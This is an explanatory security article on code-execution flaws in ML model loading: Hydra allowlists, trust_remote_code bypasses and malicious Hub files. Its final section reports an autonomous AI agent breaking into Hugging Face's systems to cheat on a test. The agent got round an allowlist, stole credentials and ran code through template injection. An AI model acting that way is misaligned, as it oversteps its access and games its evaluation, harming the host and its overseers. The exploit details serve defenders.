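That header can hold extra entries, but each must be a single piece of text, and FlexTok's settings include lists. The developers therefore wrote the settings as Python expressions, such as `[1, 2, 3]`, and stored them as text. They read them back with `ast.literal_eval()`, a standard function that accepts only plain values and doesn't run code, though a hostile expression can still crash the program or use up its memory. FlexTok then passed the decoded values straight to `instantiate()`.

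Reading the tensors and decoding the header of the safetensors file ran no code. Code ran only because FlexTok passed the decoded settings to a function that calls whatever is named in them, so converting a model from pickle to safetensors would not have prevented it.

Apple and EPFL fixed the code in June 2025. As of January 2026, the only models on the Hub that appeared to use FlexTok were EPFL's own, which had tens of thousands of downloads.

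#### How much harm the flaws caused

Palo Alto Networks had found no malicious models using any of these flaws by December 2025. The company sells a product that detects such models, so it had a commercial reason to look for them and publicise any it found. It could still have missed attacks involving private or already deleted models.

Users would have had little chance of spotting an attack. According to the study, nothing had previously indicated that the three libraries were safe only with trusted files. The Hub listed the callables in a pickle but didn't make the settings in these libraries' files easy to see. It also didn't flag NeMo or safetensors files as potentially unsafe.

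The study's wider survey found Hydra in almost 50 of more than a hundred libraries, which gives some idea of how many other projects might have the same problem. It doesn't show how many do, because a library can safely use Hydra for settings its users write themselves, and the count doesn't separate those libraries from ones that read settings from downloaded models.

### The repairs

All three projects kept Hydra and added an allowlist, but they check different things:

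| Library | Where the settings come from | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo | `model_config.yaml` inside the `.nemo` archive | Checks every `_target_` against a list of permitted prefixes, then checks the object that the name leads to |
| Uni2TS | `config.json` | Permits only listed modules, with strict validation |
| FlexTok | `config.json` or the safetensors header | Permits only listed classes, and reads settings as YAML instead of Python expressions |

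FlexTok is a small library that needs to build only a few kinds of object, so its list of classes is the simplest to reason about. NeMo supports many kinds of model and uses PyTorch and other packages. A list of every class it permits would be long and need constant upkeep, so NeMo's developers chose a broader rule and a more careful check.

FlexTok's developers also updated their documentation to warn that the library executes text from model files as code and to tell users to load only models they trust. The warning is sensible even with an allowlist, because the developers could misjudge what an allowed class can do.

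### One function under many names

After Palo Alto Networks reported the problem, Hydra's developers first drafted a change that checked the text under `_target_` against a blocklist of dangerous functions, such as `builtins.exec`, before importing anything. The researchers found the blocklist easy to evade.

The difficulty comes from the way Python modules share names. If the author of a module writes `import os` at the top, `os` becomes a name inside that module, and other programs can reach the operating-system functions through it. Python's standard `enum` module, for example, imports `builtins` under the shorter name `bltns`. On recent versions of Python, these names therefore lead to the same function:

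```
builtins.print
enum.bltns.print
```

If a blocklist contained only `builtins.print`, Hydra would refuse that name but still call `print` when given `enum.bltns.print`. Adding the second name to the list would block that name but no others. Any installed package may import the same modules under other names, and the blocklist's maintainers can't know which packages each user has.

An allowlist can fail for the same reason if it looks only at the start of a name. Suppose NeMo permitted everything beginning with `nemo.` and did no other check. One of its modules imports `os`, so the following name would pass:

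```
nemo.core.classes.common.os.getcwd
```

`getcwd` only reports the current folder, but other functions in `os` can delete files and start programs. None of these functions is really part of NeMo.

NeMo's fix addresses this by finding the object before deciding whether to call it. A function named `safe_instantiate` searches the whole configuration for `_target_` keys, including nested ones. It checks the start of each name, then uses Hydra to import the target. It then checks whether the object is a subclass of an expected class and whether its module is on a list of expected modules. Python records which module a function comes from, and on Linux `getcwd` belongs to a module named `posix`, so NeMo rejects it whatever name the file used.

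A blocklist could also compare objects instead of names, which would defeat simple aliases but still let through any function missing from the list.

NeMo's check doesn't examine what a permitted function will do with its arguments. If the allowlist covers a trusted package's function for opening pickles or starting other programs, whoever writes the configuration can choose which pickle or program. Hydra's *Execution whitelist* gives the same warning about its own allowlist and advises developers to permit functions that do one limited job.

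### Who has to check the configuration?

According to Hydra's maintainers, `instantiate()` is meant to call whatever `_target_` names, and their documentation tells programmers to use it only with trusted configurations. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Hydra-Core package* (2026) similarly says that Hydra isn't a network service and that an attack requires some other program or user to load the attacker's configuration and pass it to Hydra. In this view, the fault lay with libraries such as NeMo, which handled settings from untrusted sources as if they were trusted.

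Letting a configuration file name any function is reasonable for Hydra's original use, in which researchers write configurations for their own experiments. These researchers can usually edit the program as well, so naming any function gives them no extra power.

But Hydra's developers added the warning only after Palo Alto Networks had found the flaws, whereas pickle's documentation had carried one for many years. Three groups of experienced developers had independently made the same mistake, which suggests that the danger wasn't obvious from the function's description. Hydra's maintainers later acknowledged in *Instantiate target whitelist*, an early draft of their advice for version 1.4, that configurations now sometimes come bundled with models and checkpoints.

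By contrast, the *Security model* for Kedro, a framework for organising data-science projects, treats the people who write a project's code as trusted, but makes the framework responsible for not turning configuration into unintended code execution. Kedro's developers had to apply this rule in April 2026, when GCVE's *GHSA-9cqf-439c-j96r* (2026) described a flaw in how the framework handled logging settings, which control what a program records about its activity.

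That flaw, CVE-2026-35171, didn't depend on Hydra, because Python's standard logging system can itself read a dictionary of settings in which some entries name a callable to use. Passing an untrusted dictionary to it creates much the same problem as passing untrusted settings to `instantiate()`.

### From a blocklist to an allowlist

Hydra got its own vulnerability record. NVD's *CVE-2026-68508 Detail* (2026), published by the US government's vulnerability database on 21 August, covers all versions before 1.3.4 and specifically mentions model loaders that pass on untrusted metadata. Chainguard's *CVE-2026-68508* (2026) lists the severity as high, at 7.8 out of 10.

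Version 1.3.4 introduced the blocklist, along with an environment variable, a setting outside the program's code, that users can set to permit particular functions again. NVD describes the vulnerability as fixed in that version, but Hydra's documentation describes the blocklist as an additional layer of defence and not a complete security boundary. The documentation is the better guide, because someone who updates to 1.3.4 to clear a security scanner's warning still can't safely load a stranger's configuration.

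It is less clear whether the released blocklist can be evaded as easily as the draft. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-68508*, which credits the discovery to Curtis Carmony of Unit 42, describes the same weakness in version 1.3.4. But its account closely resembles the earlier study, down to the examples, so SecureLayer7 may not have tested the released version separately.

Hydra 1.4 replaces this approach with an allowlist, which the project calls an execution whitelist. A programmer writes it in the application's Python code:

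```python
model = instantiate(
    cfg.model,
    _execution_whitelist_="my_app.models.*",
)
```

With this list, the configuration can choose any class under `my_app.models`, while the earlier entry naming `builtins.print` fails. The list has to come from trusted code, because if a program built it from the configuration, an attacker could use that file to both name a function and permit it.

Patterns ending in `.*` work for an application's own modules and for other installed packages. For Python's standard library, the programmer must name each function exactly, so `os.getcwd` is a valid entry and `os.*` is not. Even `my_app.*` can match code from outside the application, because separately installed packages can add modules under the same name.

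#### Functions that fetch other functions

Some functions would let a configuration bypass the list. Python's `getattr`, for example, takes an object and a name, given as text, and returns whatever the object has under that name. A configuration that could call it could pick further objects through its arguments, which a check on `_target_` wouldn't cover. Hydra's *Restricted targets* explains that version 1.4 blocks `getattr` even if the programmer lists it. Version 1.4 also blocks some text-formatting functions, because a format string can follow a path from one object to another.

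A programmer can permit `eval`, which evaluates any Python expression. The documentation shows a configuration using it to calculate 40 + 2. In Hydra, this counts as an explicit decision to trust the expression. The maintainers worry that a configuration could use `getattr` to reach and alter existing code or the permissions themselves.

The blocklist remains in 1.4 for programs without an allowlist. It includes most of PyYAML, but not the safe functions that read and write YAML. Without this block, a configuration with no Python tags could have made Hydra call PyYAML's unsafe loader on text that did contain them.

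#### Frameworks and applications

A single list of permitted classes is awkward when a program uses a training framework that calls Hydra internally. The framework's developers know which of their own classes are safe to build, but they can't know the names in every application. Hydra's *Scopes and application integration* describes how each side can permit its own classes. The framework sets a list around its internal Hydra calls, the application sets another around its calls to the framework, and Hydra accepts anything on either list.

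This means application developers don't have to maintain a list for someone else's code, but if the outer application has switched off Hydra's checks altogether, an ordinary inner list doesn't restore them. A framework that needs its own list enforced even then must explicitly reset the permissions.

### What people can install now

The allowlist is not yet in a finished release. The newest version listed on *hydra-core*, pepy.tech's page of download statistics, is 1.4.0rc3 of 25 October 2026, a release candidate (a near-final version for testing). Python's installer, pip, normally ignores release candidates, so most users still get a 1.3 version with the blocklist.

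Version 1.3.2, which has no blocklist, was the most downloaded version of Hydra in the latest quarter, with 27.7% of downloads. Versions 1.3.4 to 1.3.8 together made up about 65%. These figures include automated tests, which may install the same version thousands of times, so they don't show how many people run each one. But they do show that many projects still install an old version, perhaps because someone wrote its exact number into a requirements file years ago.

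Version 1.4 won't require an allowlist either. A program without one will still run, but with a warning, and will rely on the blocklist. The maintainers plan to turn the warning into an error and remove the blocklist in version 1.5. Programmers who want the old behaviour will then have to write `UNSAFE_DISABLE_EXECUTION_CHECKS`. PyYAML moved from a warning to a required choice in much the same way, over about two and a half years.

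Some projects have their own version of `instantiate()`, which an update to Hydra doesn't change. torchtune, a PyTorch library for adapting language models, has a function based on Hydra's that reads the name from a key called `_component_`, as PyTorch's *instantiate* explains. Megatron Bridge, NVIDIA's library for large models, also has one, and NVIDIA's *bridge.utils.instantiate_utils* describes a helper that finds an object by its dotted name and imports modules as needed. Such a function doesn't by itself make a library vulnerable, because the settings may come only from the user. But a security scanner that looks for old versions of Hydra won't find these functions, and one that searches configurations for `_target_` will miss torchtune's `_component_`.

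## What does trust_remote_code do, and does leaving it off keep remote code out?

Setting `trust_remote_code=True` lets the transformers library run Python files that come with a model. These files are easier to inspect than a pickle or a Hydra `_target_` because they are ordinary source code that anyone can read on the Hub before loading the model. The flag is off by default, and leaving it off should mean that only code already installed can run. Between December 2025 and September 2026, ten vulnerability records described failures of this protection in transformers, its sister library Diffusers, the model server vLLM and the training tool InstructLab. Nine of the ten flaws let a stranger's code run.

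### Why some models come with Python files

Authors include Python with a model when a configuration file can't fully describe its architecture. Hugging Face's *Customizing models* shows how with ResNet, an image-recognition network. One Python class holds the settings, such as the number of layers and the number of categories the model can tell apart. Another class holds the model itself: which blocks to build from those settings, and how an image passes through them. The author uploads both classes with the weights:

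```
custom-resnet50d/
├── config.json
├── model.safetensors
├── configuration_resnet.py
└── modeling_resnet.py
```

The weights here are in safetensors, which does nothing to restrict the two Python files next to them.

An entry named `auto_map` in `config.json` connects these files to the library:

```json
"auto_map": {
    "AutoConfig": "configuration_resnet.ResnetConfig",
    "AutoModel": "modeling_resnet.ResnetModel"
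}
```

The names on the left are general-purpose classes in transformers that pick the right architecture for the user. Each value on the right gives a file and a class inside it. An author can also put another repository's name in front, so that the model uses code from that repository.

### From auto_map to running code

When a user loads this model, the library goes through these steps:

1. It downloads `config.json` and finds the `auto_map` entry.
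2. It checks `trust_remote_code`. If the flag is off and the library has no class of its own for the architecture, it asks the user for permission or stops with an error.
3. It downloads `modeling_resnet.py` and any neighbouring files that this file imports.
4. It copies them to a local module cache, normally the folder `~/.cache/huggingface/modules`.
5. It imports the copy, finds the class `ResnetModel` and builds the model. The weights come afterwards.

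The module cache is separate from the folder that holds downloaded weights. Hugging Face's code adds the cache to Python's module search path so that Python can import the downloaded file like any installed package.

If the author puts `print("hello")` on the first line of `modeling_resnet.py`, Python runs that line during the import in step 5, before the library has opened the weights. If the author instead puts the call inside the class, in the method that handles an image, nothing appears during loading, but the program prints "hello" every time someone uses the model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a November campaign that used the `auto_map` entry to run a password stealer.

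The flag is all or nothing, so Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* advises people to turn it on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. Reading the code is manageable for a small ResNet, but the equivalent file for a large language model can run to well over a thousand lines, and few people who want to try a model will read them all.

### What pinning a revision adds

The Hub stores repositories with git, which keeps past versions of files. If the user doesn't choose a version, the library takes the current one from a branch called `main`. The repository's owner, or anyone who has stolen the owner's password, can change `main` at any time. A user might read and approve the code on Monday, then run different code on Tuesday with the same command.

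To prevent this, users can pin the load to a commit, which is one saved version with its own hash. Hugging Face gives this example:

```python
model = AutoModelForImageClassification.from_pretrained(
    "sgugger/custom-resnet50d",
    trust_remote_code=True,
    revision="ed94a7c6247d8aedce4647f00f20de6875b5b292",
)
```

The `revision` setting also accepts branch and tag names, but a repository's owner can move those to a different commit. If `auto_map` points to code in a second repository, the user has to pin that repository separately with `code_revision`.

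Without a pinned commit, a single load can mix two versions of a repository. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), a study for the security company Zafran, found that some functions in transformers record the commit of the configuration file but don't pass it to the function that fetches the Python. If the owner uploads new code in between, the library fetches the newer code, prints a warning and runs it. Someone who controls a popular repository could briefly upload harmful code, remove it, and repeat this until some of the people loading the model downloaded it. These people would have turned on `trust_remote_code` for different code, which they had some reason to trust.

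Pinning a revision doesn't cover anything that the approved code downloads. Siddiq and colleagues ran Bandit, a tool that searches Python for risky patterns, on custom model code from the Hub, and it flagged 3,803 downloads from the Hub as unsafe.

### How many models come with code

Siddiq and colleagues were the first to count custom model code on a large scale, covering five platforms. They included a repository if it had the tag `custom_code` or contained a file with a typical name, such as `hubconf.py` or a name beginning with `modeling_`. They included every repository from OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library.

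| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Safeguards in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | Scans of every upload, warnings, and badges that confirm an organisation's identity but not the safety of its code |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | Community guidelines |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | A warning after the download |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | Maintainers review each contribution |
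| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | A prompt that asks whether the user trusts the repository |

None of the five runs custom code in a sandbox while the model loads.

The researchers also traced which code could run during loading, because a file's name doesn't show whether the library uses it. Of 128,487 Python files in these repositories, 67,009 could run. The rest were leftover files, training scripts and similar code.

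Custom code has become more common on Hugging Face. People created a few dozen repositories containing it each month in late 2022 and 4,898 in April 2025, the busiest month. Siddiq and colleagues connect that peak to the release of Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 in the same month. This guess from the dates is not very convincing, because transformers has its own classes for both families. About 64% of the custom models on Hugging Face generate text.

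The researchers also searched the code for weaknesses and malware with four tools, each of which flagged between 4.6% and 7.7% of Hugging Face's custom-code repositories. Most of the findings were minor. About 78% of Bandit's findings were `assert` statements, which are simple checks used in testing. YARA searches for signatures of known malware, but over 82% of its matches on Hugging Face were for a 3D graphics file format. The study therefore found no clear evidence of hidden malware, though a signature search can easily miss uncatalogued attacks.

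### What users think the flag does

Siddiq and colleagues read 612 relevant forum posts, bug reports and proposed code changes to learn how developers understand the flag. Some people believed that `trust_remote_code=True` only allowed the library to read a model's metadata. Others confused the flag with pinning and thought that choosing a revision turned trust on. Many complaints were practical, such as a hosting service that didn't allow custom code or an error message that left out where to set the flag. The study can't show how common these misunderstandings are, because its sample consists of people who wrote about `trust_remote_code`, often when something had gone wrong.

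Digregorio and colleagues surveyed people, most of whom had loaded or shared models themselves. They showed respondents pairs of code snippets that differed only in a safety setting, such as Keras's `safe_mode` or PyTorch's `weights_only`. Respondents' sense of security changed with the setting by more than chance would explain. The survey excerpts concern other flags, but `trust_remote_code=False` probably reassures people in the same way. Whether that reassurance is justified depends on how reliably programs enforce the setting.

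### When "off" did not mean off

The ten flaws came from a small number of design errors:

| Design error | Vulnerability | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|
| A route to the code has no check | CVE-2025-66448 | vLLM before 0.11.1 |
| A route to the code has no check | CVE-2026-22807 | vLLM 0.10.1 to 0.13.0 |
| The program always sets the flag to true | CVE-2026-27893 | vLLM 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 |
| The program always sets the flag to true | CVE-2026-6859 | InstructLab up to 0.26.1 |
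| The program reads the flag from the model's own file | CVE-2026-5241 | transformers 5.2.0 |
| The check and the loader look at different files | CVE-2026-44827, CVE-2026-45804, CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers before 0.38.0 |
| The library saves the code before checking | CVE-2026-80047 | transformers 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 |
| A separate loader ignores the flag | CVE-2026-4372 | transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x |

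#### A route with no check

vLLM runs language models on servers. An operator starts it with the name of a model, and other programs then send it requests. It has its own code for many architectures but uses a transformers function to follow `auto_map` entries.

One of vLLM's configuration classes, for NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano VL model, called this function without checking the flag, then created an object from whatever class it returned. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66448* (2025), the `auto_map` entry could point to a second repository. Someone who inspected the first would have found a normal-looking model with no Python in it.

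The fix covered that class, but vLLM had the same fault in code that ran for every model at startup. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2010* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, vLLM loaded the code for every `auto_map` entry. An attacker with some influence over the model's repository or the folder it was in could exploit this without access to the running server.

This mistake was easy to make because, in vLLM's older documentation, the helper function that fetched and ran the code had no `trust_remote_code` parameter, so programmers who called it got no reminder that the flag existed. The repaired function requires the flag as an argument and checks it before loading anything.

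#### A flag fixed at true

Even a correctly placed check fails if the program ignores the user's setting and always passes `True`. Two of vLLM's model files, for Nemotron VL and Kimi K2.5, did this when they used transformers to load the part of the model that handles images. Both passed `trust_remote_code=True`, whatever the user had chosen. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) notes that both earlier fixes missed these lines because they were on different code paths. Perhaps the developers wrote `True` because these models needed custom code when vLLM added them. Hardcoding the value saves users an error message, but it also takes the decision away from them.

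InstructLab, a tool for adapting language models, did the same in its training script. GitLab's *CVE-2026-6859* (2026) describes an attack in which someone persuades a user to run the tool with a malicious model from the Hub. In May 2026, GitLab still listed no fixed version.

#### A flag read from the model's own file

The LightGlue model matches points between two pictures of the same scene. It relies on another model to find the points, so its configuration contains a second configuration. When transformers 5.2.0 loaded the second configuration, it took the value of `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded `config.json`. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) confirms that this overrode the user's explicit `False`. An attacker could therefore give permission on the user's behalf by writing `true` in the file. Programmers who build Hydra's allowlist from the configuration make the same mistake.

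#### A check on one thing and a load of another

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and sound, has about 7 million downloads a month. It assembles a model's parts into a pipeline. A repository can supply its own Python for the pipeline if the user sets `trust_remote_code`.

The library did this in two stages. The `download` function fetched the files and checked whether they included custom code. Another part of the library then reread the downloaded folder, independently chose which Python file to use, and imported it. Zaban and Shani found that any difference between the two stages' results could be used to bypass the check.

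One such difference (CVE-2026-44827) arose when the user didn't name a custom pipeline. The variable for its name then held Python's `None`, and the loader added `.py` to this and looked for a file called `None.py`. The earlier check didn't do this, and if a repository contained a file with that name, the library ran it. The configuration needed no unusual entry, and the finished pipeline could work normally.

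CVE-2026-45804 depended on timing. Diffusers requested and checked the configuration file, then requested the rest of the repository. Without a pinned revision, each request fetched whatever was on `main` at that moment. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could get unchecked code onto the user's computer. Zaban and Shani measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds, too short to target a particular person. But the owner of a popular repository could make the change repeatedly and catch a small share of downloads. The attack worked only on a first or forced download, because the library made no second request when it already had all the files.

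The third record, CVE-2026-44513, covers three cases that the GitHub user Vancir reported. In one, someone took a model from one repository and a pipeline from another, and Diffusers searched only the first for custom code. In the other two, someone loaded a model from a local folder, so Diffusers had nothing to download and never called the function that contained the check.

Zaban and Shani describe all of these as time-of-check to time-of-use flaws, in which something changes after a program has checked it. That fits the 0.3-second gap, but in the other cases nothing had to change. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Diffusers package* gives a simpler explanation that fits those cases better: the developers had put the check in the download function instead of where the library loads code. Version 0.38.0, released around the start of May 2026, moved the check to the loading step.

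#### Code saved before the user agrees

The last and mildest record in this group concerns repositories that include a Python file, `custom_generate/generate.py`, with their own method of generating text. According to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, transformers copied this file to the module cache before asking for permission. If the user refused, the library didn't run the file but left it on the disk.

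The US cybersecurity agency CISA scored the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10, while Hugging Face scored it at 4.3. CERT/CC said that a later load of a trusted model might pick up the attacker's file from the cache. Hugging Face replied that each path in the cache includes the full commit hash of the source repository, so two repositories, or two versions of one, can't share a path. It invited the person who had reported the flaw to demonstrate a collision.

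Hugging Face seems to have the better argument. CISA scored the flaw as a total loss of confidentiality and control, which would require the file to run, and CERT/CC agrees that the check on running it worked. The affected loader still broke a rule that the library's other loaders follow, and Hugging Face corrected the order in version 5.17.0.

### A setting that fetched a program

CVE-2026-4372 is the most instructive of the ten because the code involved had nothing to do with `auto_map`. The company Pluto Security found it by tracing each value in `config.json` through transformers.

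The library turns `config.json` into a Python object. It handles some well-known settings individually, such as vocabulary size, and then copies every remaining field to the object under the same name. This lets developers of new models add settings without asking anyone. But it also let a file set fields that the library's developers meant only for internal use. Python programmers conventionally begin the names of such fields with an underscore, but nothing enforces the convention.

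One of the internal fields, `_attn_implementation_internal`, recorded which version of *attention* to use. Attention is the calculation a language model uses to relate each word to the others. It takes up much of the computing time, so there are several versions for different hardware. In March 2025, transformers began to support *kernels* from the Hub, which are small programs that do one calculation very quickly on a graphics processor. If the field's value had the form `owner/repository`, the library treated it as the address of a kernel.

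Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes what followed in vulnerable versions:

1. A user loaded a model with `trust_remote_code` off.
2. The library copied all the fields in `config.json`, including the internal one.
3. It recognised the value as the address of a kernel.
4. It passed the address to a separate package named `kernels`, which downloaded the repository and imported it as Python.

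The import ran the repository's code without the library ever checking `trust_remote_code`. The model's own repository needed only one extra line in its settings, with no Python and no `auto_map`. A careful reader could easily have taken that line for just a performance option.

The developers had guarded against part of the danger. The library removed the internal field when it saved a configuration, and when it read one, it replaced a similar public field, `attn_implementation`, with the user's choice. But it didn't remove the internal field when reading a configuration, which left users exposed.

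#### Who could have been affected

The attack worked only if the optional `kernels` package was installed. Installing transformers with all its extras also installs `kernels`.

Pluto Security lists the affected versions as 4.56.0 (released on 29 August 2025) through 5.2.x. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0, back to the library's earliest releases. Pluto Security's range is more believable because the library couldn't fetch kernels before 2025, and the company traced the vulnerable path to a change in 4.56.0.

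Public statistics show about 232 million downloads of the affected versions during the 27 weeks before the fix, but an attack also required the `kernels` package on the same machine and a user who loaded a malicious model. `kernels` had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, less than 1% as many.

As with Hydra's download figures, neither number is a count of people or computers, so the number of vulnerable machines is unknown, but 1.7 million is a better guide to the scale than 232 million. Pluto Security argues that the need for `kernels` concentrated the risk instead of reducing it, because the package is most common on machines with graphics processors, which often hold valuable data and passwords. The requirement probably both reduced the risk and concentrated it. Pluto Security demonstrated the attack on its own equipment but gives no example of a criminal using it.

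The download figures are better evidence of how slowly people update. Nearly three months after the fix, the vulnerable versions still had 7 to 8 million downloads a week, about 23% of the total. Hugging Face had given users little reason to hurry. Its release notes listed "a security vulnerability" among kernel fixes, without giving its severity or mentioning `trust_remote_code`. The public vulnerability record appeared on 24 May 2026, 81 days after the fixed version.

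#### The repair

Pluto Security reported the flaw on 23 February 2026, and Hugging Face released version 5.3.0 on 4 March with two changes. The library no longer copies `_attn_implementation_internal`, or a similar field for another part of the model, from the file. It also requires `trust_remote_code=True` for any kernel outside `kernels-community`, an official collection on the Hub.

The first change is a blocklist of two names. Pluto Security would have preferred an allowlist of the fields a file may set, but that would be awkward because custom models depend on adding their own settings. The second change matters more because even if someone finds another way to insert a kernel's address, the library won't fetch the kernel unless the user has turned the flag on.

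### Keep custom code or remove it?

With up-to-date software, leaving the flag off blocks the known routes for remote code in transformers, Diffusers and vLLM, and is much safer than turning it on. But programmers have to pass `trust_remote_code` along and check it correctly whenever they write code that might import something. vLLM's developers had to fix their handling of it three times in a few months. vLLM and Diffusers moved the check into the function that imports the code, so programmers can't forget it when they add a feature. That doesn't help if a programmer hard-codes `True`, or if a new feature has its own import function, as kernels did.

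Hugging Face took a more drastic approach with datasets. Its `datasets` library used to run loading scripts, Python files in a dataset's repository that fetched the data and arranged it in rows. The library dropped support for these scripts in 2025, so a developer can't accidentally switch them back on. Publishers now have to supply the data in a standard format such as Parquet (a file type for large tables), which the library reads with its own code.

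This change stopped old datasets that nobody had converted from loading in new versions. It also didn't make datasets safe everywhere. Zaban and Shani mention that in July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code in Hugging Face's own data-processing system.

Removing custom code from model loading would be harder than removing it from dataset loading. A dataset's publisher can usually run the script once and upload the resulting table, but the code for a new architecture has to run on the user's computer every time someone uses the model. Without `auto_map`, a researcher with a new design would have to wait for a library to adopt it, or ask users to download and run the code by hand. Siddiq and colleagues found that some developers who want to avoid the flag already copy and edit model files. This gives them a chance to read the code, but they have to maintain their own copy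 and may miss later security fixes.

The developers in that study often asked for a middle option, in which the library's maintainers add popular custom models to transformers itself. The maintainers then review the code, and users can leave the flag off. This already happens regularly. Siddiq and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to illustrate custom code, and its architecture, DeepSeek-V3, is now on Hugging Face's list of built-in configurations. The list also includes Kimi K2.5, one of the two models for which vLLM had hardcoded the flag to true.

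## Who has been attacked through model and dataset files?

Hugging Face was the victim in the best-documented case. In July 2026, an intruder used a dataset's configuration to run code on one of the company's production machines, then moved into several internal clusters. ByteDance has confirmed that an intern sabotaged its model training, but the claim that the intern used checkpoints comes from outside the company. In autumn 2026, fake models on the Hub seem to have made other people's computers mine cryptocurrency. In most other cases, researchers found a harmful file but no victim.

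Researchers have shown that many of the flaws in earlier sections, including those in NeMo and the `kernels` flaw in transformers, can be exploited, but they know of nobody who has used them in an attack.

### ByteDance's training clusters

In October 2024, posts spread on Chinese social media about a trainee who had planted harmful code in ByteDance's AI training system. Some posts put the damage at up to $10 million, and others described the trainee sitting in meetings about the problem and pretending to know nothing (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*).

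On 19 October, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training tasks, and had informed the intern's university. But it said that reports of 8,000 affected graphics processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars were "seriously exaggerated", and that the intern's actions had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models.

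ByteDance then sued, and a court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted the case on 25 November, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training*. The company sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) called it unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern, especially for so much. ByteDance alleged that the intern tampered with an internal research project in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). These reports date from the start of the case, before the court had ruled on the allegations.

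The intern was reportedly accused of tampering with code, which doesn't necessarily mean planting a harmful checkpoint. When PyTorch's developers announced their restrictive default for `torch.load`, they wrote that the intern had put code-execution exploits into checkpoints, "among other things". They linked to another account of the attack and gave no evidence of their own.

A more detailed version appeared on V2EX, a Chinese programmers' forum, the day after ByteDance's statement. The post, *蹭热度:分析了一下这两天比较火的字节跳动实习生大模型训练集群投毒用到的漏洞的原理* (CC11001100, 2024), connected the attack to CVE-2024-3568, a flaw in a transformers function that loads checkpoints from a repository. The writer had earlier set the flaw aside because people said it was hard to exploit, but returned to it after seeing chat logs about the intern that were circulating in technical groups. The flaw is real, but the post's link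 to ByteDance depends on those chat logs.

The explanation is plausible, because an intern may well have been able to write to the storage from which training jobs load their checkpoints. The company confirmed the sabotage in a statement, but no public evidence shows that a checkpoint contained the code.

### Harmful pickles on the Hub

JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported roughly 100 harmful models on the Hugging Face Hub in 2024. JFrog is a software-security company whose scanner Hugging Face now uses. One of the models was probably `baller423/goober2`, which the security researcher bayuncao uses as an example in a talk. Loading it opened a *reverse shell*, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer.

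A file like this shows what its author wanted to do, or perhaps only test, but not whether anyone loaded it. The same is true of most later finds, including the two models with reverse shells that ReversingLabs analysed under the name nullifAI, according to heise's *Hugging Face*.

An attack two years later used much the same method. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository from March 2026 that was presented as Qwen2, a language model from Alibaba. Instead of real weights, it contained a 10.2-kilobyte pickle that opened a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. The repository had 108 downloads in three days before Hugging Face removed it, though some may have come from scanners or researchers.

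Rapid7, another security company, examines a more elaborate attack in *From .pth to p0wned*. It found four `.pth` files in one suspicious account on the Hub. Two of them were 495 bytes long. Even the small image classifier from the PyTorch tutorial would take up about 250,000 bytes, so these two clearly held no useful model.

When a user opened one of the files with an unrestricted `torch.load`, the pickle ran an operating-system command. In two of the files, this command fetched a script from the attacker's server and ran it without saving it to disk. In a third, the pickle itself contained the script. The script checked the computer's processor type, then downloaded and started a matching program, built with a tool named VShell, that gave the attacker remote control. The third file's script downloaded this program from the Hub account that hosted the pickles, so the download would have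 looked like ordinary Hugging Face traffic to a network administrator.

The attacker had a working control server, which makes this look more like a real attack than a researcher's test. The use of VShell is consistent with either, because its developer designed it for authorised security testing, but criminals and suspected state-sponsored groups now use it too. Rapid7 doesn't name a victim, and Hugging Face was already showing a warning about the files when Rapid7 found them.

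### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's own machines, called workers, open and process the datasets that people upload. An attacker targeting a worker therefore doesn't have to persuade anyone to download a file.

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems through a malicious dataset (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI has said that its own models were responsible, and that they were looking for secret information to cheat on a test they were being given.

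#### How the dataset ran code

The first disclosure mentioned two ways of running code: a dataset loader that accepts remote code, and a template in a dataset's configuration. Hugging Face gave a more precise account on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes two attacks, only the second of which ran code, on a single loader that followed the dataset's configuration.

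The first attack used HDF5, a format for large arrays, to read private files on the worker. An HDF5 file can point to a separate file that holds its data. The agent's dataset pointed to the worker's own files, so the worker opened them and returned their contents as if they were data. The agent obtained passwords, access tokens, and the source code of the program processing the dataset.

The loader had an allowlist, which blocked the agent's earlier attempts to reach an internal cloud service, according to the security company Elastic. But the list covered only web addresses, not paths on the local disk, so the agent could switch to those, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

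The second attack used Jinja2, a Python library that fills in text templates and evaluates any expressions they contain. The agent put an expression into a description of where to find the parts of a dataset. When the worker filled in the template, the expression went from one Python object to another until it reached `exec`, and the worker ran the agent's code. Hydra's developers blocked some text-formatting functions because of a similar danger.

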